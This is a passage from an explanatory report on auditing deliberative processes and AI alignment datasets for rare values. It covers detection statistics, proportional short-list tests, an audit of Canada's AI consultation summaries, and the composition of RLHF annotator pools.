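Both estimates assume that people were drawn independently and at random. In an assembly, members hear one another, so a value that one person raises may soon be repeated by another. If this happened to all 20 values in the example, no value would have been heard only once, and both estimates would fall to zero. Organisers should base the estimates on what members said before the discussion began. Recruiting friends together causes the same problem, which organisers can reduce by counting how many groups mentioned a value instead of how many people did.

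Purposive sampling has the opposite effect. If researchers choose each person for having something new to say, many values will come up only once, and the estimates will stay high even when little is missing. When a process combines a random sample with a separate group, researchers should calculate the estimates from the random sample alone.

As with the minimum detectable prevalence, organisers should calculate the estimates separately for each group that matters. Suppose five of the 500 people stutter, and each of them gives a different value. Within this group, f₁ and n are both five, so the estimated chance that the next person who stutters will add a new value to the group's list is 100%, compared with 4% for the sample as a whole. No value came up twice, so the usual Chao formula would divide by zero. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* gives a version for such cases:

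((n − 1) ÷ n) × f₁ × (f₁ − 1) ÷ 2

For these five people, it gives an estimate of at least eight unheard values. Five people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is a good reason to talk to more people who stutter.

Like the detection formula, the estimates don't cover people whom organisers can't reach. If a health service recruited by telephone and heard each value on its list at least twice, both estimates would be zero, even though patients who never answer may hold values it hasn't heard. The service could write to a few dozen of those patients, ask what matters to them, and see how many of their values are already on the list.

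## Auditing a process from invitation list to final text

After a process ends, auditors can review each stage in order and look for where people with rare values, or the values themselves, dropped out. They need records from every stage, some of which can't be reconstructed later. For example, if nobody recorded which groups ignored the invitation, there may be no way to find out.

### Following one group through the process

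Suppose the health service in the earlier examples has held an assembly of 40 people about its automated phone line. The service's medical records show which patients have difficulty speaking, so auditors can count them at each stage.

| Stage | Patients with a speech difficulty | All patients | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered with the service | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5.0% |
| On the mailing list | 4,000 | 92,000 | 4.3% |
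| Invited | 430 | 10,000 | 4.3% |
| Volunteered | 9 | 392 | 2.3% |
| Seated | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Came to every session | 1 | 36 | 2.8% |
| Words in the transcripts | 600 | 60,000 | 1.0% |

The mailing list, which is the sampling frame here, leaves out 20% of patients with a speech difficulty but only about 7% of the others. Auditors can see this only because they can compare the list with a second source, the medical records. In a city, they might compare the population register with the census, or with a charity's estimate of how many people are homeless.

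The next loss came at the volunteering stage, when about 2% of the invited patients with a speech difficulty said yes, compared with 4% of the others. If patients with a speech difficulty had been as willing as the others, the chance of nine or fewer volunteering would have been about 2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

The make-up of the panel reveals much less. If a group makes up 5% of the population, its proportional share of a 40-seat panel is two seats, but a random panel would give it one seat or none 40% of the time. For a group that makes up 1%, the figure is 94%. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* recommend comparing the panel with census data, which is a reasonable check for sex or age but can't show whether a process treated a rare group fairly. Response rates are a better test because they come from thousands of invitations.

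The OECD also suggests using transcripts to measure how long members of different groups speak. Someone who stutters may need longer to say the same thing, so the table counts words instead. This member spoke 1.0% of the words, while an equal share would have been 2.8%. The member could just be quiet, so the auditors should ask them in private whether anything went unsaid.

### What the process could have missed

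Auditors should next work out the minimum detectable prevalence, using the number of people who actually took part. With 36 members who mention every concern they have, it is 8%. To adjust for people who hold back, auditors need to estimate the elicitation rate (q), for example by having members write down their concerns privately before the first session. If they write down 80 concerns and 40 of these appear in the session notes, q is about one half, and the minimum detectable prevalence rises to 16%. The true figure is probably higher, because people may leave some concerns off a private form too.

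Only one patient with a speech difficulty came to the assembly, so the minimum detectable prevalence for this group is 95%, even if that patient mentioned everything. The assembly therefore can't claim to know what these patients want.

The last step is to trace each recorded value into the final text. A log should give the participant's own words, the number of people who raised the value, and whether the drafters kept it, merged it with another value or dropped it. Suppose members raised 60 values, and only one person raised each of 40 of them. If the final text includes 15 of the 20 values that several people raised but only 4 of the other 40, the drafters have in effect used popularity as their test of importance. A short text has to leave things out, and many of the 36 missing values may be trivial, but somebody should read them all and ask how much each one matters to the person who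 raised it.

Auditors need a different check for values that were merged into broader ones. If the drafters turned "time to finish a sentence" into "the line should be accessible", auditors can ask whether a phone line that hangs up after three seconds of silence would satisfy the new wording. If it would, the text no longer includes the original value.

### What to publish, and who should audit

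| Step | What to publish | What the OECD asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Which groups the list leaves out, and how the auditors know | An equal chance of selection for everyone |
| Response | Invitations and acceptances by group | An account from organisers of groups they found hard to reach |
| Panel | Quotas, and each group's share of the panel and the population | A comparison with the census |
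| Attendance and speaking | Attendance and share of words by group | Equal chances to speak, checked through observation and member surveys |
| Minimum detectable prevalence | The figure for the whole process and for each group that matters, with the assumed q | Nothing comparable |
| Recorded values | Every value, the number of people who raised it, and what happened to it | A report that includes views without majority support |

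The OECD's criteria also cover matters that this audit doesn't, such as whether the question was neutral and whether the government replied to the recommendations. The criteria are mostly about how well a process treated the people who came.

In its 2020 survey of deliberative processes, the OECD found that 67% relied on members' own reports for evaluation, while only 7% had an independent evaluation. Members' reports can show whether they felt heard, but they leave out people who were never invited. The OECD recommends independent evaluators for longer processes, such as those of four days or more, and advises organisers to plan the evaluation while designing the process.

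Publishing all the figures could expose individual members. If only one member has a speech difficulty, a table of words spoken by each group would show how much that person spoke. The OECD wants evaluators to publish their evidence in aggregate and to protect confidentiality. Independent auditors could see the full figures and publish only "fewer than five" for very small groups.

### Auditing a short list

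Many processes end by choosing a short list from a long one, and auditors need a way to judge the choice. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for deliberative polls, in which a representative sample discusses an issue in small groups and puts questions to experts. Participants propose far more questions than the experts have time to answer, so a moderator picks a few.

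The test uses a standard called justified representation, which applies the n/k rule for panel seats to lists. With n participants and a list of k items, a group of n/k people with similar wishes deserves one item. In the original version, each participant marks the items they approve of. According to *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026), a list fails if at least n/k people all approve of the same item but none of them approves of anything on the list. The standard is lenient because a list passes if even one person in each such group approves of something on it.

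Participants in a deliberative poll don't mark every question, so De and colleagues estimate how well a question suits someone from its similarity to the question that person proposed. They measure similarity with an embedding model, which converts texts into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A person's score for the list is the similarity between their own question and the closest one on the list. The list fails if some left-out question would give each of at least n/k people a higher score than any of them gets from the list.

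De and colleagues also measure how close a list comes to passing or failing. They find the largest group that could object in this way and calculate

α = size of that group × k ÷ n

This is the smallest α for which the list satisfies every group larger than α × n/k, so lower is better. The list meets the basic standard when this value is below 1.

For example, suppose five patients each propose a question about the phone line, and a moderator picks the two from patients A and B, which are both about waiting times. Patient C asked whether callers will have time to finish a sentence, D asked whether the line cuts people off when they pause for breath, and E asked whether callers can still reach a human. The similarities below are invented.

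| Patient | Similarity to the closest chosen question | Similarity to C's question |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For each left-out question, the algorithm tries every score in the middle column as a threshold. It counts the patients who are at or below the threshold with the current list but would be above it with the left-out question. For C's question, a threshold of 0.2 gives a group of one (C), 0.3 gives two (C and D), and 0.4 gives three (C, D and E). At 1.0 the group is empty. No other question can produce a larger group, because A and B already have a perfect match. So α is 3 × 2 ÷ 5, or 1.2, and the list fails.

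If the moderator replaces B's question with C's, the largest group that could object shrinks to one person, and α falls to 0.4. No list of two questions could lower α further, since three of the five patients would still not have their own question on it.

### How moderators and language models scored

De and colleagues applied the test to 12 sessions, eight on reforming American democracy and four on AI. They compared the moderators' choices with random ones, with questions that GPT-4o wrote to summarise the proposals, and with the best possible selection of participants' own questions, which they found using an optimisation program.

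| How the list was made | Range of α | Sessions above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (average of 100) | 1.08–1.46 | 12 of 12 |
| Moderator | 0.74–2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| Language model (average of 100) | 0.55–1.05 | 3 of 12 |
| Language model (best of 100) | 0.28–0.58 | 0 of 12 |
| Optimisation program | 0.24–0.53 | 0 of 12 |

Moderators did worse than a random choice in three sessions. In the worst one, about a fifth of the 293 proposed questions were closer to one omitted question than to any on the moderator's list. The language model's average list beat the moderator's in ten sessions and lost in two. Its best list beat the optimised selection in three sessions, tied in three and lost in six, including all four of the larger sessions on AI. The model can beat the optimised selection because it writes new questions, while the selection can only include existing ones.

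None of these scores is low enough to protect a rare value. With ten slots, the basic standard protects only groups of 10% or more, and protecting a 1% group would require an α below 0.1. Even the optimised lists could leave out groups of 2.4% to 6.6% of the proposers. De and colleagues also count each proposed question as one participant, so the audit leaves out anyone who didn't propose a question.

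A list can also pass the basic test very easily. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) cites a study in which one or two popular opinions were typically enough for a list of eight to pass, so the test didn't constrain the other six or seven. The paper recommends a balanced version, which limits how many people each item can represent. Organisers worried about rare values can also fill the spare places with high-stakes concerns that only one or two people raised, and the list will still pass the basic test.

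When a list fails, auditors can publish evidence of the failure as well as a score. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) uses the term "witness" for a group that shows a selection to be disproportionate. In the phone line example, the auditors could report that C's question would have served three of the five patients better.

Counting the different concerns a list covers also helps, because it gives a concern raised by one person as much weight as one raised by hundreds. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) uses this kind of measure for lists of arguments, and also measures how early in the list the coverage comes and how much of the participants' support the list captures. It warns that any one of the three measures is misleading on its own.

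### The audit of Canada's AI consultation

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, asked the public 26 questions about the country's next AI strategy. More than 11,300 people sent about 64,600 responses. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department used several language models to sort the responses into themes, had people check the results, and used the output to draft its report.

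Staff wanted the models to put at least 90% of responses in the right category. This target does little to protect rare values, because a system could misfile every response about a value that appears in 1% of responses and still be right 99% of the time if it made no other errors. ISED also took outside advice on how to search for minority opinions, and it published the responses, so others could check its work.

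Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the official summaries of two topics with the English responses behind them, 2,496 on education and skills and 2,757 on safety and public trust. Of the 2,861 people who responded, 2,392 answered on both topics, so the second topic is not an independent test of the first.

Each summary was six sentences long. Mahajan used embeddings to find the summary sentence closest to each response and took the similarity between them as that person's coverage. Average coverage was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. For comparison, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. Average coverage by the random responses was 0.565 and 0.579, so the official summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower.

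Six random members of the public could represent the rest better than an official summary, though the comparison may be somewhat unfair. A response joins one person's answers to as many as three questions, so it can touch on more subjects than a single sentence. Responses may also resemble one another in style. Each gap is about two standard deviations of the random scores, so perhaps one random draw in 50 would do as badly as the official summary. Mahajan reports a probability below one in 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of that size. Mahajan also points out that random quotations wouldn't make a coherent policy document.

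The paper's headline exclusion rates, 16.9% and 15.3%, are much less informative than they seem, because Mahajan counts people as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. In a normal distribution, 15.9% of people fall below that line however good the summary is. The rate for education would be 31.8% with a cut-off of half a standard deviation and 1.6% with a cut-off of two. Anyone who uses this measure to compare drafts should apply the first draft's cut-off to later ones, or the rate may barely change as the summary improves.

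The audit's most important result concerns which people fall below the line, which the definition doesn't determine. Mahajan used software to group similar responses and a language model to label the groups.

| Topic | Group of responses | People | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
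| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

The groups with the worst coverage were highly critical, and the order of the groups stayed the same whichever cut-off Mahajan used. But one sceptical group had almost complete coverage, so criticism doesn't explain all the differences. Half of a group in favour of transparency and regulation fell below the cut-off, even though ISED's summary opens by saying that trust depends on transparency and accountability. The summary also mentions "strong skepticism toward generative AI", and a later passage, which Mahajan didn't audit, says that people were divided.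 ISED may therefore have reported the views of some people below the cut-off in words that the software didn't recognise as similar to theirs.

Mahajan also found that the summaries contained only 13% of the key phrases in the responses on education and 18% of those on trust, although most of the phrases in the summaries came from the public. Mahajan calls this pattern "inconsistent with good-faith compression". That goes too far, since any six-sentence summary of thousands of responses will leave out most of their phrases.

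Even the worst-covered groups made up about 7% of responses, so they are not rare by the standards used here. A value shared by 1% of respondents would have had about 25 holders, hidden inside a larger group. The best evidence on such values is that people whose responses were unusual for their group were covered less well. This was the strongest predictor of coverage Mahajan tested, though some of the effect is inevitable in a six-sentence summary.

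Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, used chatbots to summarise 32 papers from the government's expert task force and compared the results with the official summary. Geist found that the experts disagreed over how quickly and broadly to regulate AI, but that the official summary left out most of this disagreement. The comparison covers the experts' papers, not the public's responses, but ISED analysed both in the same way.

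*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, by the technology news site BetaKit, counted keywords in the public's responses. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. The official report gave no figures for how many people raised each theme. Keyword counts are crude, since someone who mentions "ethics" may not be worried about it, but even rough figures in the report would have shown readers which concerns were common.

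The earlier steps of an audit are hard to apply to an open consultation, which has no invitation list. In Canada's 30-day consultation on its AI strategy, only 3,146 participants gave their age group. Of those, 5% were 65 or older, compared with nearly a fifth of Canada's population. Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. Even a perfect summary of the responses would have represented only the people who managed to respond.

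### The trouble with text similarity

Both audits assume that if two texts have similar embeddings, a person who wrote one will feel represented by the other. This can fail in either direction. "I wait too long on the line" and "The line should wait longer for me" share most of their words but express different concerns. In Mahajan's example of the opposite problem, someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement". The similarity may be only moderate even though the summary covers the point. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

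De and colleagues tested three embedding models on pairs of questions from Quora. A pair that people had marked as duplicates scored as more similar than a pair with different meanings about 87% of the time. That is good enough to find broad themes, but it leaves many mistakes. De and colleagues also did not ask participants whether the similar questions met their needs.

Results for small groups also depend on which model auditors choose. In one session on AI agents, De and colleagues selected the best ten questions according to one model, with an α of 0.29. The same questions scored 0.40 under a second model and 0.86 under a third. All three scores pass the basic test, but the largest group left out is 2.9% of the proposers under the first model and 8.6% under the third.

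In the Canadian audit, different models gave the same status to 86% to 91% of people, partly because most people are above the cut-off under any model. If two models each put 16% of people below the cut-off and match on 86% overall, then more than two in five of the people excluded under one model are not excluded under the other. But the same groups had the worst coverage under each model, so the finding about critical groups is more reliable than any individual's score.

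Auditors could instead ask people how well a text represents their views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 4,500 Americans write down their opinion and then rate how well an AI-written summary represented it. When general-purpose language models tried to predict these ratings, the correlation never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect. A smaller model trained on the ratings reached about 0.48, which is still too low to replace asking people. Using this model to rate summaries, the researchers tested 18 language models and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority views.

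A health service could send its draft to participants and ask each of them what is missing. An average rating of the draft could hide problems with rare values, as it could with the merged values cards. But if 20 values each came from only one person, the service can contact all 20 people and ask whether the draft still contains what they meant.

### Keeping rare values in the result

The OECD recommends that members be free to write a minority report, with support, and that it appear in an appendix to the main report. This works well for a group that lost an argument, but less well for one person who holds a rare value and would have to write the report alone. That person may never have disagreed with anyone, and the other members may not have thought the point worth a recommendation.

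A register of single mentions would require less of that person. Organisers would list every value that only one or two people raised, in the participants' own words, after removing details that could identify them. The list would include some jokes and misunderstandings but would rarely be long. The bigger danger is that nobody reads it. The OECD already expects governments to accept a panel's recommendations or explain publicly why not, and organisers could similarly ask for a brief reply to each entry in the register.

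Organisers can also choose a voting rule that gives small groups some power over the result. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues discuss the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a group and uses votes to choose one. Its voting method, the Schulze rule, favours majorities. Suppose 99 of 100 drafts are neutral and voters see them as interchangeable, while the other draft insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, it wins.

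Chooi and colleagues propose choosing only from the proportional veto core. Under this standard, a group with a share s of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the options to it. For example, 30% of voters can block any draft that they all rank below more than 70% of the drafts. The minority ranks the insulting draft below the other 99, so it can block that draft if it makes up more than 1% of the voters.

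The rule protects smaller groups when there are more options. With m options, a group needs more than 1/m of the voters to block even the option it likes least. The Habermas machine generates 16 drafts at a time, so a group would need more than 6.25% of the voters. In a choice between the automated phone line and the receptionists, it would need more than half.

Generating more drafts lowers this threshold, but the number needed rises quickly. Since nobody can list every possible statement, Chooi and colleagues use random samples and allow a margin of error, ε. Groups smaller than ε get no protection, and the number of drafts needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², ignoring smaller factors. Protecting a group of 1% would therefore take on the order of 10,000 drafts or more. For a value that rare, requiring decision-makers to answer the concern in writing before they vote takes much less work.

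## Checking who labels AI alignment data

The datasets developers use to train and test AI models need auditing too. The annotators who rate or compare answers for a dataset make up its annotator pool.

Developers often use the judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers use annotators' comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The main model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the main model directly on the comparisons. Annotators can also rate answers on a scale, and developers can turn the ratings into comparisons.

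A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, r, and predicts that the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Suppose a health service trains an AI receptionist on annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies. 99% of annotators prefer replies that move the call along, and 1% prefer replies that give callers time to finish a sentence. The reward model fits these comparisons best when it scores the first kind of reply higher by ln 99, or about 4.6. It correctly predicts the size of the minority, but a receptionist that learns to maximise its score will hurry every caller. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

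### Who is in the pools

The first well-known pools of labelers were small. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic's first preference dataset, from the same year, had 115 annotators, according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. All the dataset's comparisons were in English, and only one person judged the answers to each prompt. OpenAssistant was much larger. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that it had 13,000 volunteers and covered 35 languages, but that 89.1% of the volunteers were male and their median age was 26.

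Later researchers tried to recruit a wider range of people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The UK and US samples roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and quotas elsewhere stopped any one region from dominating. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

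Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers also built subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, which include 2,215 of the annotators.

Some of the newest annotator pools are narrower. For *PrivacyAlign*, a dataset about what AI agents should keep private when they send messages for someone, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) accepted only graduates who were fluent in English. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans and Germans to test how the choice of annotators affects a model.

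| Pool | People | Countries | Languages | Recruitment | Conditions and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75, living in 38 | English | Prolific | Aged 18 or over |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Labelling platform | Training, attention tests, audits of explanations |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 | US, Germany | English, German | Prolific | Attention checks |
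| PrivacyAlign | 599 | More than 20 | English | Prolific | A degree, fluent English, aged 21 or over, 200 earlier submissions, 99% approval rate |

A pool of annotators can have an unusual geographic mix and still share a common gap, too few people without a degree. The annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, came from India (56%), Nigeria (24%), Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but the company that supplied them generally looked for people with at least a bachelor's degree.

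### What leading developers disclose

Researchers usually describe their annotators when they release a dataset, but companies disclose much less about the data behind their own models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their main models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics companies were least open about. IBM scored 95, but a middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36.

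One indicator covers the pay, location and labour protections of the people who produce training data. Others cover the main sources of human-made data and the instructions people received. None covers the number of annotators, their ages, or how many judged each answer. A company could therefore get a perfect score without giving an auditor enough information to calculate the minimum detectable prevalence.

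*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which did not report how often annotators agreed. The public datasets may therefore be a poor guide to the annotator pools behind commercial models. An auditor with access to a company should ask how many different people labeled the data, how many judged each item, and why anyone was removed.

### How rare a value each pool can detect

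Auditors can calculate the minimum detectable prevalence both for a whole pool and for the few people who judge a single item.

| Pool | People in the pool | Minimum for the whole pool | People per item | Minimum for one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 0.20% | 1 | 95% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 0.08% | At least 10, on 2,582 prompts | 26% or less |
| PrivacyAlign, training items | 599 | 0.50% | 2 (median) | 78% |
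| PrivacyAlign, test items | 599 | 0.50% | 3 (median) | 63% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume random selection and an elicitation rate of 100%. For PRISM, the 0.20% applies at best to English speakers who work on Prolific.

The figure for the whole pool matters when everyone answers the same open question. Kirk and colleagues asked all 1,500 participants to describe their values and how an AI model should behave, so someone who stutters could have asked for patience. But some values come up only in reaction to a particular answer, and for those the relevant figure is the one for a single item.

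If one person in a hundred holds a value, about six of PrivacyAlign's annotators would hold it. Each annotator judged six items, so those six people made 36 judgements in total. If the value is relevant to one item in a hundred, there is only a 30% chance that any of them judged a relevant item. Community Alignment would have about 36 annotators who hold the value. Its median annotator made 67 comparisons, so together they would have made roughly 24 relevant comparisons.

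In PRISM, participants chose their own topics, so someone who stutters could start a conversation about phone calls. This makes a rare value more likely to come up. But nobody else rated the same answers, so the ratings can't show whether other people would have agreed.

### More items or more raters

With a fixed budget for ratings, covering more items means having fewer people rate each one. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) studies this trade-off for tests that compare two AI models. Such tests often use three to five ratings per item, which Pandita and Homan trace to research on training models, not testing them.

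Researchers simulated raters based on real datasets, along with two models, one of which was slightly worse at matching the raters. They then looked for how many items and raters a test would need to reliably reveal the difference. In one set of simulations, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item.

On another dataset, of toxic comments, the best number of raters per item depended on how Pandita and Homan scored the models. When they counted how often each model matched the most common rating, they needed at least 2,500 ratings, and one rater per item gave the clearest result. When they scored how closely each model matched the full spread of ratings, 1,000 ratings were enough, and 120 raters per item gave the clearest result. However, 1,000 ratings at 120 per item would cover only about eight items, far too few to represent a whole subject. Across datasets, they found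 that more than ten raters per item were often worthwhile for measures that account for disagreement.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for people bringing the same habits to every item they rate. This makes differences between models harder to establish and requires a larger budget, but adding raters per item was still an efficient use of it.

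These studies are about telling two models apart. The split between items and raters per item matters less for detecting a rare value. Suppose a budget pays for 3,000 ratings, 1% of people hold the value, and it is relevant to 1% of items. With 1,000 items and three raters each, ten items are relevant and they get 30 ratings in total. With 100 items and 30 raters each, one item is relevant and it also gets 30 ratings. If 30 different people give those ratings, the chance that at least one of them holds the value is 26% in both cases.

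Choosing items on which the value is likely to matter would help more. If 300 of the 3,000 ratings go to one conversation in which an AI receptionist interrupts a caller, there is a 95% chance that at least one person who holds the value rates it.

Spreading the work over many people also helps. Tamber and colleagues let each annotator do only one batch of six items. If each had done 60 items, about 60 people could have produced the same number of annotations, and the minimum detectable prevalence for the pool would have risen from 0.5% to about 5%.

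### Who is missing

Most of these annotators came from online platforms, so people who are offline could not be selected. *RealityTest* (2026), a dataset about how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, acknowledges that its Prolific participants are active internet users who chose the task and worked for an hourly rate. Prolific's workers outside the UK and the US are mostly in Europe and North America, so Kirk and colleagues ran separate studies in 33 countries to get a better geographic balance.

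Speakers of most languages are missing too. PRISM and PrivacyAlign required English. Community Alignment also allowed four other languages, but someone in India who speaks only Tamil couldn't take part. OpenAssistant nominally covered 35 languages, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as mostly English and Spanish.

Some annotator pools include no older people. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), which trains models on conflicts between values, used 30 annotators aged 18 to 40 to help check its dataset. The reviewers judged over 98% of the labels correct and agreed with one another about 97% of the time. This suggests the labels are sound, but it doesn't show whether people of 70 would agree. Age mattered in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, where people aged 51 to 60 rated answers 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did.

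The gap is hard to measure for disabled people. Kirk and colleagues asked about age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and country, but they don't list disability among the basic demographics. If 1% of participants stutter, PRISM includes about 15 people who do, and a researcher could identify them only if they mentioned it. One exception is a project cited in *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), in which people who stutter helped write the guidelines for labelling stuttered speech.

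Quality checks can also exclude people with relevant experience. In an example from PrivacyAlign, a health worker asks an AI agent to email a school about a boy's eyesight. One draft also reveals that his mother has lost her job and has skipped her own blood pressure medicine to pay for his. Requiring a degree and 200 earlier submissions probably leaves fewer people in the pool who have had to choose between their own medicine and a child's, although graduates can judge whether these details are private and some of them will have been poor.

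No form can cover every experience that might matter. Munir and colleagues tested another approach with 104 people in the United States and Canada, who labelled ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had reported relevant experience in answer to Prolific's screening questions. Before labelling, 60 of the 104 talked to a chatbot about a related story and their own lives, then received a short written summary of what they had said. The other 44 went straight to the posts.

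The researchers then analysed the explanations that 24 of the participants gave for their labels. Among participants whom the screening had classed as lacking relevant experience, 10% of explanations drew on lived experience without the conversation, compared with 48% after it. This was often experience that the screening had not covered. For example, some people who labelled posts about gender drew on their class or the region where they grew up.

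The conversation also made people's labels less alike, which suggests it didn't simply push everyone towards the same view. But the sample was small, and people who have just discussed their lives with a chatbot may bring up their experiences because they think the researchers want them to. If the effect is real, developers could raise the elicitation rate in their existing pools. The conversation and related steps added roughly 11 minutes per person.

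### When the majority decides the label

A larger pool doesn't help if developers discard what its minorities say. Many datasets keep only the most common rating of each item, which leaves out everyone who disagreed with it. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets of online comments and found that, on average, between 26% and 47% of an item's raters disagreed with the majority.

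Suppose 1% of annotators would call an answer harmful because of something they have experienced, and everyone else would call it harmless. With one rater per answer, 1% of such answers get the label "harmful". With three raters and a majority vote, the label requires at least two raters who have had the experience, which happens for about one answer in 3,400. With ten raters, such answers practically never get the label. Adding raters makes it more likely that someone notices the harm but, under majority voting, less likely that the label reflects it.

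Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. Participants rated 1,761 answers to prompts related to gender, with about three people per answer, and disagreed on about 85% of them. The researchers trained separate models on all the individual ratings, on majority labels, and on several other versions of the data. Training on all the ratings reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on majority labels. Some of the larger reduction may be due to the amount of data, since there were 5,475 individual ratings of toxicity but at most 1,761 majority labels.

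A single reward model will favour the majority even if developers keep every rating, so keeping the ratings isn't enough to protect a rare value. Tamber and colleagues also kept the annotators' reasons. When their AI judge scores a new answer, they give it what each annotator wrote about earlier answers to the same prompt. The judge therefore receives one person's explanation that a message reveals too much, even if the other annotators saw no problem. It may still give a lone objection little weight, which developers could test by adding and removing such objections.

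Data cleaning can remove minorities before anyone counts votes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations don't express real preferences, because people often answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This is a good reason to check annotation quality, but it also means the rule for removing annotators can decide a large share of the labels.

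*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that if developers treat annotators as legitimate stakeholders, they should not remove them for disagreeing with one another or with the designers. Developers could still screen out careless work by showing annotators some items twice and removing those who often contradict themselves, while keeping those who consistently disagree with everyone else.

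### When all the answers are alike

Annotators can choose only among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the comparisons can't show that anyone wanted a religious one, however many people take part.

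To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. The researchers prepared three of the replies, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. The fourth was a language model's default reply.

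Most of the requests tested one of two broad contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first is between secular and traditional values. The second is between self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy, and survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both contrasts.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the range they covered matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four replies from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Newer models may do better, but developers would have to check.

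As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four replies at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%.

The researchers also tested whether models could learn more from the varied replies. They used an AI judge to simulate annotators who always preferred one value, such as tradition, and trained models on its choices. With ordinary replies, the trained models expressed the chosen value hardly more often than the originals did, even when the replies came from the 21 different models in PRISM. With varied replies from a single model, the trained models expressed the value more than the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

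The effect on detection could be large. Suppose 1% of people hold a value and each annotator judges one set of answers. If 15% of the sets include an answer that reflects the value, the elicitation rate can't exceed 15%, and developers need at least 1,996 annotators for a 95% chance of recording the value at least once. If 60% do, the minimum falls to 498.

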